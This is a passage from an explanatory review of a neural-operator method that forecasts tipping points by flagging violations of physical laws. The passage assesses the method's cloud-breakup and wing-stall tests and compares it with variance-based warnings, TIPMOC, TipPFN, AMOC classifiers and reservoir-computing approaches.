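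The small timing error is also less impressive because the runs are similar. By the time carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 ppm, the random walk has typically moved it about 9 ppm off the common path. The concentration is then growing by about 124 ppm a year, so the date it reaches the threshold typically varies by only 0.07 years, or 26 days, between runs. As in the Lorenz test, if the training data stopped at the tipping point, an alarm that only detected the end of the training range could be almost as accurate as the one reported.

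### Did the network's memory help?

The RNO predicted the cloud model only slightly better than the two comparison networks. The table gives the relative L² errors.

| Steps ahead | Simulated time | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 days | 0.0234 | 0.0246 | 0.0285 |
| 2 | 0.7 years | 0.0326 | 0.0342 | 0.0360 |
| 4 | 1.4 years | 0.0449 | 0.0472 | 0.0481 |
| 8 | 2.8 years | 0.0614 | 0.0647 | 0.0645 |
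| 16 | 5.6 years | 0.0852 | 0.0860 | 0.0868 |

At 16 steps, the RNO's error is 1 per cent lower than the MNO's and 2 per cent lower than the RNN's. Its largest advantage in the table is 18 per cent, over the RNN at one step. These results contradict the team's claim, in the introduction to the 2023 preprint, that the RNO outperformed both networks "by orders of magnitude" on all three systems tested at the time, including the clouds.

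The errors were probably similar because information from earlier intervals adds little to a forecast of the cloud model. Its sea temperature adjusts on a timescale of about 50 days, so only about 8 per cent of a disturbance remains after one 128-day interval. Apart from the steady growth in carbon dioxide, almost everything that determines the next interval is in the latest one. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, where the RNO had a much larger advantage, the networks had to follow moving waves, and forecast errors build up from step to step.

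The networks differed more in their tipping-point forecasts than in their prediction errors, which is possible because the alarm depends on how well the predicted variables balance. The RNO's alarm was closer to the true tipping time than those of the MNO and the RNN at most of the false-alarm rates the team tried, and its error hardly grew as the rate increased. This is weak evidence that the RNO is better for this purpose, because there were only five test runs, all on nearly the same carbon dioxide path. The method was still more useful here than the traditional warning signals, variance and autocorrelation, which mostly failed to rise before the clouds broke up.

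The RNO may have a practical advantage at longer intervals. The team found that the RNN, which works on lists instead of functions, became much less accurate as the interval grew.

### What does 2.45 years of warning mean?

Carbon dioxide grows by 10 per cent a year in the simulated runs, which adds up to 26 per cent in 2.45 years. If the clouds break up at 1,300 ppm, the alarm comes at about 1,030 ppm. The real concentration has recently grown by roughly 2.5 ppm a year, or about 0.6 per cent. At that percentage rate, a 26 per cent rise takes

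ln(1.26) / ln(1.006) ≈ 39 years

If the concentration instead kept rising by 2.5 ppm a year, going from 1,030 to 1,300 ppm would take more than a century.

The tipping forecast ran for seven steps of 128 days each, which is shorter than the 10-step sequences the team used to train the network. The Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky forecasts ran for longer than the network had in training. A forecast 39 years ahead would need 111 steps, and the team reported errors only up to 16 steps, so these results don't show that the method can give 39 years of warning.

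Longer steps could reduce the number of predictions but wouldn't change the model's response time. The model settles in 50 days because it treats the ocean as a layer 1 metre deep. Singer chose this depth for convenience, since it doesn't affect the model's final state. In the global model, whose upper ocean layer is typically about 30 metres deep, the same adjustment takes about four years. The 2.45-year forecast covers about 18 of the simple model's settling times, which would correspond to more than 70 years with the deeper layer. Scaling by carbon dioxide instead gives 39 years, so there is no single way to convert the simulated lead time into a real one.

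Slower growth in carbon dioxide would probably make the timing less precise as well. The 0.03-year error corresponds to a 0.3 per cent change in concentration. At the real growth rate, the same change takes about six months, so the error would be about six months if the alarm went off at the same concentration. If the network's forecasts failed more gradually under slower forcing, the physics loss could take years to cross the threshold.

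Real clouds also vary much more than those in the test, where the only randomness comes from small variations in carbon dioxide. The five-equation model has no seasons, storms or El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. In Singer's global model, low cloud cover varied substantially from year to year at several of the Pacific sites, possibly because of El Niño and shifts in the tropical rain belt. A network trained on such data, or on real observations, would make larger errors before the tipping point, which would raise the alarm threshold and could delay the warning.

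## How well did it forecast the stall of a wing?

The wing test used less physical knowledge than any of the others. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues checked the forecasts only against the rule that slow-moving air doesn't compress or expand. The method still forecast stall well when the wing tilted slowly, even in a faster flow than the network had trained on. But it forecast only a short way ahead, which for an airliner coming in to land would be about a twentieth of a second.

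### Lift, stall and the Reynolds number

A wing stalls when air separates from its upper surface and lift drops or stops growing. Lift is the part of the air's force at right angles to the oncoming flow, and the angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets that flow. At small angles of attack, the air follows the upper surface and lift grows with the angle. Beyond a certain angle, the air separates and leaves a region of slow, swirling flow above the wing.

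The wake, the disturbed air behind the wing, can also change abruptly. *Airfoil wake modification with Gurney flap at Low-Reynolds number* (2017) gives examples for wings with a small strip along the rear edge. At 0 degrees the wake is steady. At 6 degrees the wing sheds single vortices that spin alternately clockwise and anticlockwise, and at 9 degrees it sheds vortices in pairs. A wake transition is a change from one such pattern to another.

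The angles at which these changes happen depend on the Reynolds number:

Re = UC/ν

U is the speed of the air, C is the chord (the distance from the front of the wing to the back), and ν is the air's viscosity divided by its density, about 0.000015 square metres per second near the ground. Viscosity smooths the flow when the Reynolds number is low, but the flow breaks up into eddies of many sizes when it is high.

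The team used Reynolds numbers of 1,000 and 5,000. A wing with a 5-centimetre chord reaches the higher value at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Kouser, Xiong and colleagues studied the same wing shape at a Reynolds number of 1,000, with very small drones in mind, in *Direct Numerical Simulations on the three-dimensional wake transition of flows over NACA0012*. An airliner wing with a 4-metre chord, landing at 70 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 19 million, or 3,700 times the team's higher value.

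### The simulated wing

The wing has a NACA 0012 section, a standard symmetrical shape with a maximum thickness of 12 per cent of its chord. The team simulated ten runs at each Reynolds number, each from a different starting state. In every run, the wing stays level while the incoming air changes direction, which raises the angle of attack by 0.33 degrees per time unit (the time the air takes to travel one chord).

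At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the only tipping point is stall. At 5,000, a wake transition precedes stall. The team marked all the tipping points by hand from graphs of lift over time. This requires some judgement because lift fluctuates once the wing sheds vortices, and an error of half a time unit would equal half the forecast horizon.

The simulation divides the air into about 200,000 cells. For the networks, the team sampled the velocity on a regular grid with points 0.01 chords apart and kept a region about 2.5 chords long and 2.3 chords high. The data at each moment are two velocity components at about 57,000 points, compared with three numbers in the Lorenz test. The wing test is therefore the main evidence that the method can handle large systems.

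### A law with two terms

If u is the horizontal velocity of the air and v is the vertical velocity, the rule is

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

The left-hand side is the divergence of the flow. In a square of air with sides of 0.01 chords, if air enters on the left at a speed of 1.00 and leaves on the right at 1.02, the first term is 0.02/0.01 = 2. To balance the extra air leaving on the right, v must be 0.02 lower at the top of the square than at the bottom, which makes the second term −2. If the forecast has the same v at the top and the bottom, the divergence is 2, and more air leaves the square than enters it.

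The physics loss is the overall size of the divergence across the region. It doesn't involve pressure, viscosity or the Reynolds number, so the team could use the same loss in every wing test.

Some wrong flows also pass this check, but it probably works in practice because nothing in the network forces u and v to balance. The network learns the balance from examples, and its errors in the two components are unlikely to cancel in an unfamiliar flow.

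Some of the rise in the loss may come from the grid instead, because the team estimates slopes from differences between grid points. With the usual formula, an eddy half as wide but equally fast produces about eight times the error in these estimates. If stall creates smaller eddies, the loss would rise somewhat even if the network predicted them correctly. That would help the alarm in this test, but the alarm would then partly be detecting small eddies. Computing the same loss for the true flow would show how large this effect is.

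### The direct forecasts

In the direct tests, each network learned from data from before a tipping point and then forecast that tipping point at the same Reynolds number. The forecasts extended one time unit ahead, in ten steps of 0.1. The networks had trained on sequences of only three steps.

At a Reynolds number of 1,000, the RNO predicted the time of the stall more accurately than the MNO and the RNN at every false-alarm rate shown. At 5,000, it predicted both the wake transition and the stall at least as well as the other two. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues report the timing errors only in graphs.

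The networks' prediction errors before each tipping point show a different order. The table gives relative L² errors.

| Forecast | Steps ahead | RNO | MNO | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall, Re 1,000 | 10 | 0.0215 | 0.0220 | 0.0222 |
| Stall, Re 1,000 | 25 | 0.0553 | 0.0603 | – |
| Wake transition, Re 5,000 | 10 | 0.0294 | 0.0291 | 0.0269 |
| Wake transition, Re 5,000 | 25 | 0.0631 | 0.0611 | 0.0621 |
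| Stall, Re 5,000 | 2 | 0.0070 | 0.0105 | 0.1314 |
| Stall, Re 5,000 | 8 | 0.0413 | 0.0146 | 0.1371 |

Before the wake transition, the RNO was slightly less accurate than the RNN and the MNO at every range the team reported. The RNN was the most accurate up to 15 steps, and the MNO was the most accurate after that. Before the stall at 5,000, the RNO was the most accurate at two steps, but by eight steps its error was nearly three times the MNO's. The RNO's memory therefore didn't make it better at predicting the flow in general.

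A likely reason is that the velocity field already shows most of what the network needs. The air at the edge of the region comes in at the current angle of attack, so the network can get the forcing from a single snapshot. The angle also rises at the same rate in every run of the main test, so the network doesn't need past data to infer that rate.

The RNN failed badly on one problem, forecasting the flow between the wake transition and the stall. Its error of 13 per cent is worse than it sounds, because much of the region is smooth air that is easy to predict. If all the error lay in a wake covering a tenth of the region, it would be about 40 per cent of the flow there. The RNN's physics loss was also very noisy around the stall. But the comparison may not be quite fair to the RNN, because its hidden state had only 64 dimensions in this test, compared with 248 to 1,024 in the other tests.

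These results are good evidence that the alarm doesn't depend on the RNO. The MNO also produced useful alarms, and at the higher Reynolds number its physics loss behaved much like the RNO's, rising slightly around the wake transition and more around the stall.

### Forecasting beyond the training data

The team then asked the networks for tipping points further from their training data.

| Training data | Tipping point to forecast | α | Result |
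|---|---|---|---|
| Re 5,000, before the wake transition | Stall, Re 5,000 | 0.11 | All three networks accurate |
| Re 1,000, before stall | Wake transition, Re 5,000 | 0.14 | RNO best |
| Re 1,000, before stall | Stall, Re 5,000 | 0.11 | RNO best |

In the first row, the training data ended at the wake transition, but the alarm went off at the stall. The larger rise in the loss at the stall must therefore reflect something about the stall itself. This is evidence that the alarm doesn't merely detect the end of the training range, a possibility the Lorenz and cloud tests had not ruled out.

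However, the alarm can't have worked the same way for both events. In the direct test, networks trained on data from before the wake transition raised an alarm at that transition. In the transfer test, similarly trained networks had to raise no alarm there but raise one later for the stall. Either the team set the threshold with data from after the wake transition, or it ignored alarms until the transition had passed. Both options require knowing that the transition has happened and doesn't matter. A forecaster who didn't know about it would probably have mistaken its alarm for a warning of the stall.

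The RNO's advantage was clearest when the networks were trained at one Reynolds number and tested at another. After training at 1,000, it forecast both tipping points at 5,000 better than the MNO and the RNN did. With α = 0.11, the RNN gave no alarm for the wake transition. The RNO's transfer is impressive because the flow at 1,000 has no such wake transition.

The reason the RNO did better is less clear. Memory may help a network adjust to a new flow, since the warm-up gives it four recent intervals to learn how that flow behaves. But size may also explain the result, because the RNO was again the larger network, with 18 Fourier layers in its three-cell version to the MNO's four. Testing an MNO of equal size would show which explanation is right.

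These comparisons use little data. If the team used δ = 0.001, as in the Lorenz test, an α of 0.11 requires about 310 calibration windows. A single run supplies that many while the angle rises by about 10 degrees, so the calibration set may contain only one or two runs. Those runs would also have to come from a Reynolds number of 5,000 for the false-alarm rate to be meaningful there, because a network trained at 1,000 is likely to make larger errors at 5,000 from the start. The transfer therefore reduces the need for training data, but calibration still requires data from the new flow.

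### Tilting the wing faster

In two further tests, the angle of attack rose by 1.32 and 5.0 degrees per time unit, 4 and 15 times as fast as before. All three networks forecast the stall accurately at the slower rate, but at the faster rate they tended to forecast it late unless the team used a larger α.

The faster case is called dynamic stall. In static stall, the angle rises slowly enough for the flow to adjust, and the wing stalls at roughly the angle where it would stall if held still. When the angle rises quickly, the air can stay attached well past that point. A strong vortex then forms near the front of the wing and briefly adds lift, but the lift collapses when the vortex moves away. Dynamic stall is a familiar problem for helicopter blades, whose angle changes during every turn of the rotor.

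The forecast was harder for at least two other reasons. One time unit now covered 5 degrees of tilt instead of 0.33, so the network had to predict a much larger change in the same ten steps. Each run also contained less data, because the wing reached 20 degrees in four time units, which gave only 40 intervals, compared with about 600 in the main test. Fewer calibration windows also mean a larger margin in the threshold formula.

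Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues describe these tests as showing that the method is robust to the rate of change. The tests show that it can work at different rates, but the team trained new networks for each one. Forecasting would be harder for a network trained on slow tilting if a sudden gust hit the wing, and neither these tests nor the run without a tipping point covers that case.

Other researchers are working on dynamic stall directly. UC San Diego's *Dynamic Stall Precursors and Prediction* describes a project that searches detailed simulations for flow patterns that tend to come before a stall, then estimates the probability of stall from how closely the current flow resembles those patterns. This approach seems to need examples of stall, unlike the Caltech-led method, but it would be a useful comparison for the case where the physics alarm came late.

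### How long is one time unit?

For the landing airliner, one time unit is

4 metres / 70 metres per second = 0.057 seconds

The wing in the main test tilts by 0.33 degrees in that time. This corresponds to nearly 6 degrees per second on the airliner, and the fastest test corresponds to almost 90 degrees per second.

A pilot couldn't react to a warning of 0.057 seconds, and even an automatic system would have trouble using it, because the forecast takes time to compute. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, the RNO took about 0.02 seconds per step on the team's graphics processor, so ten steps would take about 0.2 seconds, by which time the wing would already have stalled. A newer processor would be faster, but the wing data are larger. The system would also need measurements of the air's velocity at thousands of points around the wing, which ordinary sensors don't provide.

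Forecasting further ahead would help. In the two easier cases, the networks' errors were still only about 6 per cent after 25 steps, but 25 steps cover just 0.14 seconds for the airliner.

### Real wings are three-dimensional

The simulated air is only three cells (0.002 chords) deep along the wing's span, so the flow is effectively two-dimensional. Real flow at these Reynolds numbers is often three-dimensional. *Biglobal resolvent analysis of separated flow over a NACA0012 airfoil* (2025) reports that at an angle of attack of 14 degrees, the flow becomes three-dimensional at a Reynolds number between 750 and 1,000. In *Two- and three-dimensional wake transitions of a NACA0012 airfoil*, Gupta, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found more than one kind of three-dimensional instability by 8 degrees at a Reynolds number of 5,000.

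The two-dimensional results may still be a reasonable guide to the order of events. In three-dimensional simulations, Gupta and colleagues found that the vortex pattern changed in roughly the same way when they averaged the flow along the wing. The exact angles are less certain. *Hysteresis of two-dimensional flows around a NACA0012 airfoil at Re = 5000* (Marquet, Leontini and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same wing can have two different repeating flows under the same conditions, so the pattern can depend on the flow's history. It also discusses a mismatch between simulations and experiments, which may come from three-dimensional effects.

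A third dimension would change the alarm too. Air can then move along the wing, at a velocity w, and the rule becomes

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂w/∂z = 0

In a single slice through the flow, the first two terms no longer have to cancel. A correct forecast of u and v could therefore have a high loss, and the loss might rise simply because the flow had become three-dimensional. To avoid this, a forecaster would have to predict all three velocity components or use an average along the wing. Air also compresses noticeably at an airliner's cruising speed, so the check would need to include its density.

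### Could it help to design aircraft?

Design is a more realistic use than a warning in flight, because a designer doesn't need the answer within a fraction of a second. Designers still want faster predictions, according to Jane Bae, the Caltech aerospace engineer on the team. In Caltech's *Improving Aircraft Design with Machine Learning and a More Efficient Model*, an article about a different project, she says a fully resolved simulation of even a simple aircraft would need "billions or even trillions of grid points". That is at least 5,000 times the number of cells in the wing simulation. Wind-tunnel tests are effective, but too expensive to repeat for each of the hundreds of prototypes in a design process.

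The method as tested would save a wing designer very little simulation. Each forecast starts from true data, so the designer would still have to simulate the flow until one time unit before the stall. If a wing stalls at 10 degrees, a run in the main test takes about 30 time units to reach that angle, and the network replaces only the last one, or about 3 per cent of the simulation. To be useful in design, the network would have to start from a much smaller angle and predict hundreds of steps, or transfer from one wing shape to another. The team varied the Reynolds number and the speed of tilting, but used the same wing shape throughout.

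## How does it compare with other ways of forecasting tipping points?

The Caltech-led team compared its alarm with traditional early-warning signals on the cloud model, but not with any other machine-learning method for forecasting tipping points. A wider comparison has to rely on what each method requires and what it produces. The alarm needs no examples of tipping, predicts when tipping will occur, and has worked on a much larger system than most of its rivals have. However, it requires a physical law and enough data to train a network on the system. Several rivals need no law, and one can work from 128 measurements or fewer.

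### Early-warning signals

Traditional early-warning signals rely on critical slowing down, the slower recovery of a system near a bifurcation. In dx/dt = r − x², the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size grows from 0.5 to 5 as r falls from 1 to 0.01.

Scientists can rarely push a climate system to see how fast it recovers, but weather and other noise push it constantly. If small random shocks of strength σ act on x, its variance around the stable state settles at

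σ² / (4√r)

When recovery is slower, the effect of each shock lasts longer and adds to the effects of later ones. As r falls from 1 to 0.01, the variance rises, also tenfold, from 0.25σ² to 2.5σ². The autocorrelation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 to 0.82.

Most of the rise in variance comes late. When r has fallen to 0.25, three-quarters of the way to the bifurcation, the variance has only doubled. Masuda (2026) explains in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* that this pattern is typical of saddle-node bifurcations. For several other types of bifurcation, the variance grows in inverse proportion to the remaining distance, so it would have quadrupled by the same point.

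To look for these signals, researchers usually remove the slow trend from a record and compute the variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window. They often summarize the result with Kendall's τ, which is the share of window pairs in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A steady rise gives a τ of 1, a steady fall gives −1, and no trend gives about 0.

### Was the cloud test fair?

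Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues computed two traditional signals, variance and autocorrelation, for all five variables of the cloud model. Autocorrelation didn't rise in any of them, and variance rose only for cloud fraction, with a τ of 0.89. For the other two variables they plotted, the τ for variance was −0.83 and −0.69. The τ for autocorrelation ranged from −0.59 to −0.33 across the three plotted variables. The team concludes that traditional signals are unreliable in the systems it studied, although it tested them on only one of the four.

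Carbon dioxide grows by 10 per cent a year in these runs, which makes the signals hard to measure. The growth is slow compared with the model's recovery time of about 50 days, as the theory requires. But estimating a variance takes data spanning many recovery times, and each of the team's windows covers only a quarter of the record. If the record ends at the tipping point, after about 12.4 years, each window lasts 3.1 years. That is only about 23 recovery times, and carbon dioxide grows by a third over the window. A variance estimated from so little data is typically off by about 30 per cent.

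The source of the noise may be a bigger problem. The only randomness in the runs comes from small variations in carbon dioxide, which stay the same size in parts per million throughout. The effect of carbon dioxide on radiation grows roughly with its logarithm, so an extra 1 ppm has less than a third as much effect at 1,300 ppm as at 400 ppm. Variance is proportional to the square of the effect, so by the time the clouds break up, the same variations would cause less than a tenth as much variance, enough to cancel a tenfold rise from slowing down. Weather also constantly disturbs real clouds, and that disturbance wouldn't fade as carbon dioxide's effect does.

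The autocorrelation could rise only slightly. If the team used daily values, matching the simulation's time step, a recovery time of 50 days already implies a correlation of about 0.98 between one day and the next.

Even the rise in the variance of cloud fraction may not reflect slowing down. In this model, cloud cover becomes more sensitive to changes in the circulation as the deck begins to thin, so equal disturbances cause larger swings even if recovery is just as fast. A high τ is also weak evidence of an approaching tipping point. Masuda simulated a system with steadily growing noise but no tipping point, and its variance had an average τ of 0.87, higher than the 0.78 in a system that was about to tip.

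The cloud test therefore shows that the usual signals would have given poor warning in these runs. It provides little evidence about whether they would work for real clouds under slower forcing.

### When do the signals have skill?

Slower forcing doesn't guarantee a useful signal. *Probabilistic anticipation of AMOC transitions under critical forcing magnitudes and rates* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a box model to study the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries warm, salty water north. A box model divides the ocean into a few large regions, each with a single temperature and salinity. Fresh water makes the North Atlantic less salty and therefore less dense, which weakens the circulation.

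Without noise, and with a very slow increase in fresh water, the modelled AMOC collapses at 0.53 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second). With noise, it collapses at about 0.43 on average. Zhang and colleagues raised the fresh water to 0.42 sverdrups over 800 years and then held it there, so that some runs collapsed and others didn't. 150 and 200 years before a collapse, variance and autocorrelation could not be used to tell the two groups apart at all.

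A likely reason is that all the runs have the same forcing. Slowing down can show that the circulation as a whole has become less stable, but chance largely determines which runs collapse. Slowing down may therefore reveal the danger even if it doesn't pick out those runs.

How well a forecasting method works depends more on the cause of tipping than on the system. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods by the probability that each gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen run that tips than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The trend in variance scored 0.925 on an AMOC model that tips through a bifurcation, but only 0.270 on one that tips because the forcing changes too fast, where variance tended to rise more in the runs that didn't tip. Its average across 15 datasets was 0.572,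 only slightly better than guessing.

### Looking at the shape of the rise

Masuda tries to get more out of the variance by checking how it rises. Near a bifurcation, it should follow the curve

V(u) = a(u_c − u)^(−γ) + b

Here u is the forcing, u_c is the value at which the system tips, and a, b and γ are constants. Masuda's method, TIPMOC, fits this curve and a straight line to the data each time a new value arrives. When the curve fits clearly better three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and gives the fitted u_c as the expected tipping point. In one run on a simple system that tips at u = 3.08, it raised the alarm at 2.70 and predicted a tipping point of 3.19.

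TIPMOC detected the approaching tipping point in 93 to 100 per cent of runs in each of seven tests. It also raised no alarm in 200 runs of two systems that don't tip, including the one with steadily growing noise. Its predictions of where the tipping point lay were much less reliable. Depending on the test, 21 to 91 per cent of them had an error of no more than a tenth of the distance from the starting forcing to the tipping point. When TIPMOC raised an alarm earlier, it tended to place the tipping point too early.

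TIPMOC assumes that the system settles at each value of the forcing, and Masuda used 100 measurements at each value. It therefore suits a slow experiment better than the cloud runs. Masuda didn't apply it to real data, because there is still little experimental evidence that variance grows along such a curve.

### Learning from simulated collapses

Variance and autocorrelation may miss other patterns that come before tipping. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury and colleagues trained a neural network to find such patterns in a large set of simulated systems. The network estimates whether a bifurcation is approaching and which type it is. A forecaster can apply it to a new system without knowing the system's equations, but the network doesn't predict when the tipping point will occur.

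Zhang and colleagues trained a similar classifier for the AMOC alone, on runs from the 800-year scenario. They used 50,000 runs in which the circulation collapsed and 50,000 in which it didn't, keeping a tenth for validation and another tenth for testing. The network takes any 200-year stretch of AMOC strength and returns the probability of a collapse. A forecaster can therefore update the estimate as new data arrive, without deciding in advance how far ahead to look.

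About 100 years before the collapse, the network's estimates for the collapsing runs rose above the range that held 99 per cent of its estimates for the safe runs. It also had some skill at 150 and 200 years, where the traditional signals had none. It often remained accurate on other forcing scenarios, but did worse when the fresh water increased quickly. Training it on runs from all the scenarios reduced this weakness.

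The real ocean would be a harder test, because the training and test runs came from the same box model. Zhang and colleagues also prepared each record by subtracting the average of the runs that didn't collapse. Someone with only the real ocean's record would have to get that average from a model, and any error in the average would look like a change in the circulation.

*Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics* (Hillier, Sleeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that forecasts the circulation's whole future path, whereas a classifier returns a probability. The network is a surrogate, a fast imitation of a slower simulation that divides the Atlantic, Pacific, Southern and deep oceans into six boxes. The researchers trained it on 24,909 simulation runs with at least one collapse, selected from 1.4 million runs of 1,000 years each. The network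 reads 50 years of data, predicts the next 25, and then continues from its own predictions.

The network correctly predicted 97.7 per cent of the 389 Atlantic collapses in the test runs, and the correlation between predicted and true collapse times was 0.934. However, it received the exact random changes in fresh water in advance, which no real forecaster could know. When Hillier and colleagues withheld this information, the correlation fell to 0.860. The network also learned only from runs that contained a collapse, so it may predict one too readily. A simpler four-box version, trained on equal numbers of runs with and without a collapse, gave the right outcome in 395 of 401 test runs.

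The surrogate network's main advantage is speed. Only about 1.5 per cent of randomly chosen runs collapse, so finding 1,000 collapses takes about 67,000 runs. The original simulation takes 31 hours to complete them on one processor core, while the network takes 4 minutes on a single graphics processor.

Both AMOC methods depend on a simulation that already collapses in the right way. If the simulation's threshold is wrong, the network learns the wrong threshold. The physics alarm could in principle avoid this problem, because a forecaster could train its network on observations from before the tipping point, but so far the Caltech-led team has trained it only on simulations.

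### One network for many systems

Sevinchan and colleagues' method, TipPFN, doesn't need to be retrained for each system. They trained it on about a million artificial forecasting tasks drawn from about 120,000 randomly generated systems. Each system has a two-variable core that can tip through one of three types of bifurcation. The core influences 14 other variables, which also interact with each other at random.

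The network learns to estimate how much of the way to the tipping point remains:

Λ = 1 − λ

Here λ is the forcing, on a scale from 0 in a safe state to 1 at the bifurcation. If Λ is 0.2, the forcing has covered 80 per cent of the distance to the bifurcation. For a new system, a forecaster gives TipPFN a record of up to 128 time steps and, if possible, a few earlier records of the same system as examples. The network then estimates Λ for the present or the future, with an uncertainty range.

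The table compares its scores with those of the 2021 classifier and the trend in variance. As before, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | 2021 classifier | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 datasets | 0.678 | 0.859 | 0.613 | 0.572 |
| AMOC model, bifurcation | 0.853 | 0.940 | 0.948 | 0.925 |
| AMOC model, rate-induced | 0.257 | 0.913 | 0.102 | 0.270 |
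| Compost bomb, rate-induced | 0.767 | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.481 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.674 | 0.816 | 0.674 | 0.515 |
| Noisy laboratory experiment | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0.476 | 0.565 |

With two examples, TipPFN has by far the best average. Without them, its lead over the 2021 classifier is small, and even that comparison gives TipPFN an advantage, because it can use several variables at once while the classifier uses only one. The classifier also requires at least 500 time steps, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch or pad the shorter records.

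The examples matter most for rate-induced tipping, which was not part of the training. On the rate-induced AMOC model, TipPFN's score rises from 0.257 without examples to 0.913 with two. However, the real AMOC has no modern record of a collapse to use as an example. Simulated examples may work instead. In an experiment on the extinction of water-flea populations, they helped TipPFN even more than real ones did.

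### Forecasting from the record before tipping

The methods most similar to the Caltech-led one also learn from a system's behaviour before it tips. Most of them use reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the output layer. In an early example, *Predicting Critical Transitions in Multiscale Dynamical Systems Using Reservoir Computing* (2019), Lim, Wettlaufer and colleagues predicted abrupt transitions at least several time steps ahead.

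In *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020) gave the network the value of the forcing as an extra input. A forecaster can train such a network at several safe values and then run it at values the system hasn't yet reached. Their tests included a collapse in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, an equation the Caltech-led team later used.

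Patel and Ott handled cases where the forcing is unknown by replacing it with a number that rises steadily with time, which lets the network learn that the system's rules are changing. They also added random errors, drawn from the network's errors in training, to each prediction to imitate the noise in the real system. They aimed to predict both the tipping point and the behaviour that follows it.

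That approach works if the network extrapolates correctly beyond the tipping point, whereas the physics alarm works if the network fails there, so the two could complement each other. Patel and Ott's network could not predict a tipping point with hysteresis until they combined it with a rough scientific model. They suspect that when there is hysteresis, a network trained only on data from before the tipping point usually cannot predict what follows. The physics alarm worked on the cloud model, which has hysteresis.

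*Unsupervised learning for anticipating critical transitions* (Panahi and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to unknown forcing. According to Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, its method estimates the hidden forcing with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. The method also uses reservoir computing, which they consider unsuitable for large spatial systems at varying resolutions.

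A further method, from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, needs no forcing data, physical law or examples of tipping, and it still gives a date. They fit a new reservoir computer to each section of the record and calculate how stable the fitted network is. The measure depends on the kind of motion:

- For a resting state, they use the rate at which the slowest-fading disturbance grows or shrinks. This rate is negative while the state is stable and reaches zero at the tipping point.
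- For a repeating cycle, they use the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks over one cycle, which reaches 1.
- For chaos, they use the rate at which neighbouring paths separate, which falls to zero when the chaos is about to give way to regular motion.

They then fit a curve to the trend and extend it to the critical value. In simulations of four types of bifurcation, the estimated stability closely followed the true values. They also applied the method to transitions into and out of chaos in the Lorenz equations and to eight real datasets, and estimated a date for an AMOC collapse.

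The predicted date depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In dx/dt = r − x², the rate for the stable state is −2√r. Suppose r starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 per unit of time, so that the bifurcation comes at t = 100. At t = 36, r is 0.64 and the rate has risen from −2 to −1.6. A straight line through these two values reaches zero at t = 180, 80 units too late. Li and colleagues use low-order polynomials, which can follow a curved trend, but a curve that fits past data well can still give the wrong date. Each of their bifurcation tests used 20,000 data points, far more than many climate records contain.

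### Was the Caltech-led method the first?

The table sets the physics alarm beside the methods described above, except for the three reservoir methods that are closest to Patel and Ott's.

| Method | Data needed | Physics needed | Type of tipping | Output | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and autocorrelation | One record before tipping | None | Bifurcation | A trend | Five-variable cloud model, in the team's test |
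| TIPMOC | Many measurements at each value of the forcing | None | Bifurcation | Alarm and critical forcing | Network of 100 interacting species |
| 2021 classifier | Simulated tipping in many systems | None for the new system | Bifurcation | Probability and type | One variable at a time |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100,000 runs, half with a collapse | A simulation of the system | All three causes combined | Probability | Two-equation AMOC model |
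| Hillier and colleagues | 24,909 runs with a collapse | A simulation of the system | Collapse under noisy forcing | Future path and date | Six-box ocean model |
| TipPFN | A short record, preferably with examples | None for the new system | Bifurcation and some rate-induced | Distance to tipping | 16 variables |
| Patel and Ott | A record before tipping | None, or a rough model if there is hysteresis | Bifurcation | Future path, including after tipping | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation |
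| Li and colleagues | A long record before tipping | None | Bifurcation, from rest, cycles or chaos | Date | Lorenz equations and eight real datasets |
| Physics alarm | Several runs before tipping | One law, sometimes with the future forcing | Bifurcation and rapid stall | Date | Airflow at 57,000 points |

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues claim that their method is the first that can handle any kind of tipping point in any system that varies in space and time, while working with whole functions. The team posted the first version of its paper in August 2023, so the 2026 methods don't affect this claim. The work from 2020 and 2022 does limit it, because Kong and colleagues and Patel and Ott had already trained networks on behaviour before tipping and applied them to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a system that varies in space and time.

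The team's comparison of methods is unfair to Patel and Ott, whose network forecasts tipping points after training only on pre-tipping data. The comparison lists their method as unable to do this, because measuring the network's error requires the true future. That is correct for one of their observations, the jump in error when a system tips, but the tipping point also appears in the forecast itself.

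The claim to handle any kind of tipping point is also too strong, because the physics alarm appears to miss tipping caused by noise alone. Zhang and colleagues have a better claim to cover all three causes, at least in one simple model, because they estimate a probability. This is a more realistic goal than predicting a date when chance decides the outcome.

The claim holds in a narrower form. Reservoir computers work on fixed-length lists of numbers, and none of the earlier methods in the table combines a neural operator with an alarm for broken physical laws. The wing test is also by far the largest in the table. These are advances, though the wing results suggest the operator matters less than the alarm.

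### Is there a common benchmark?

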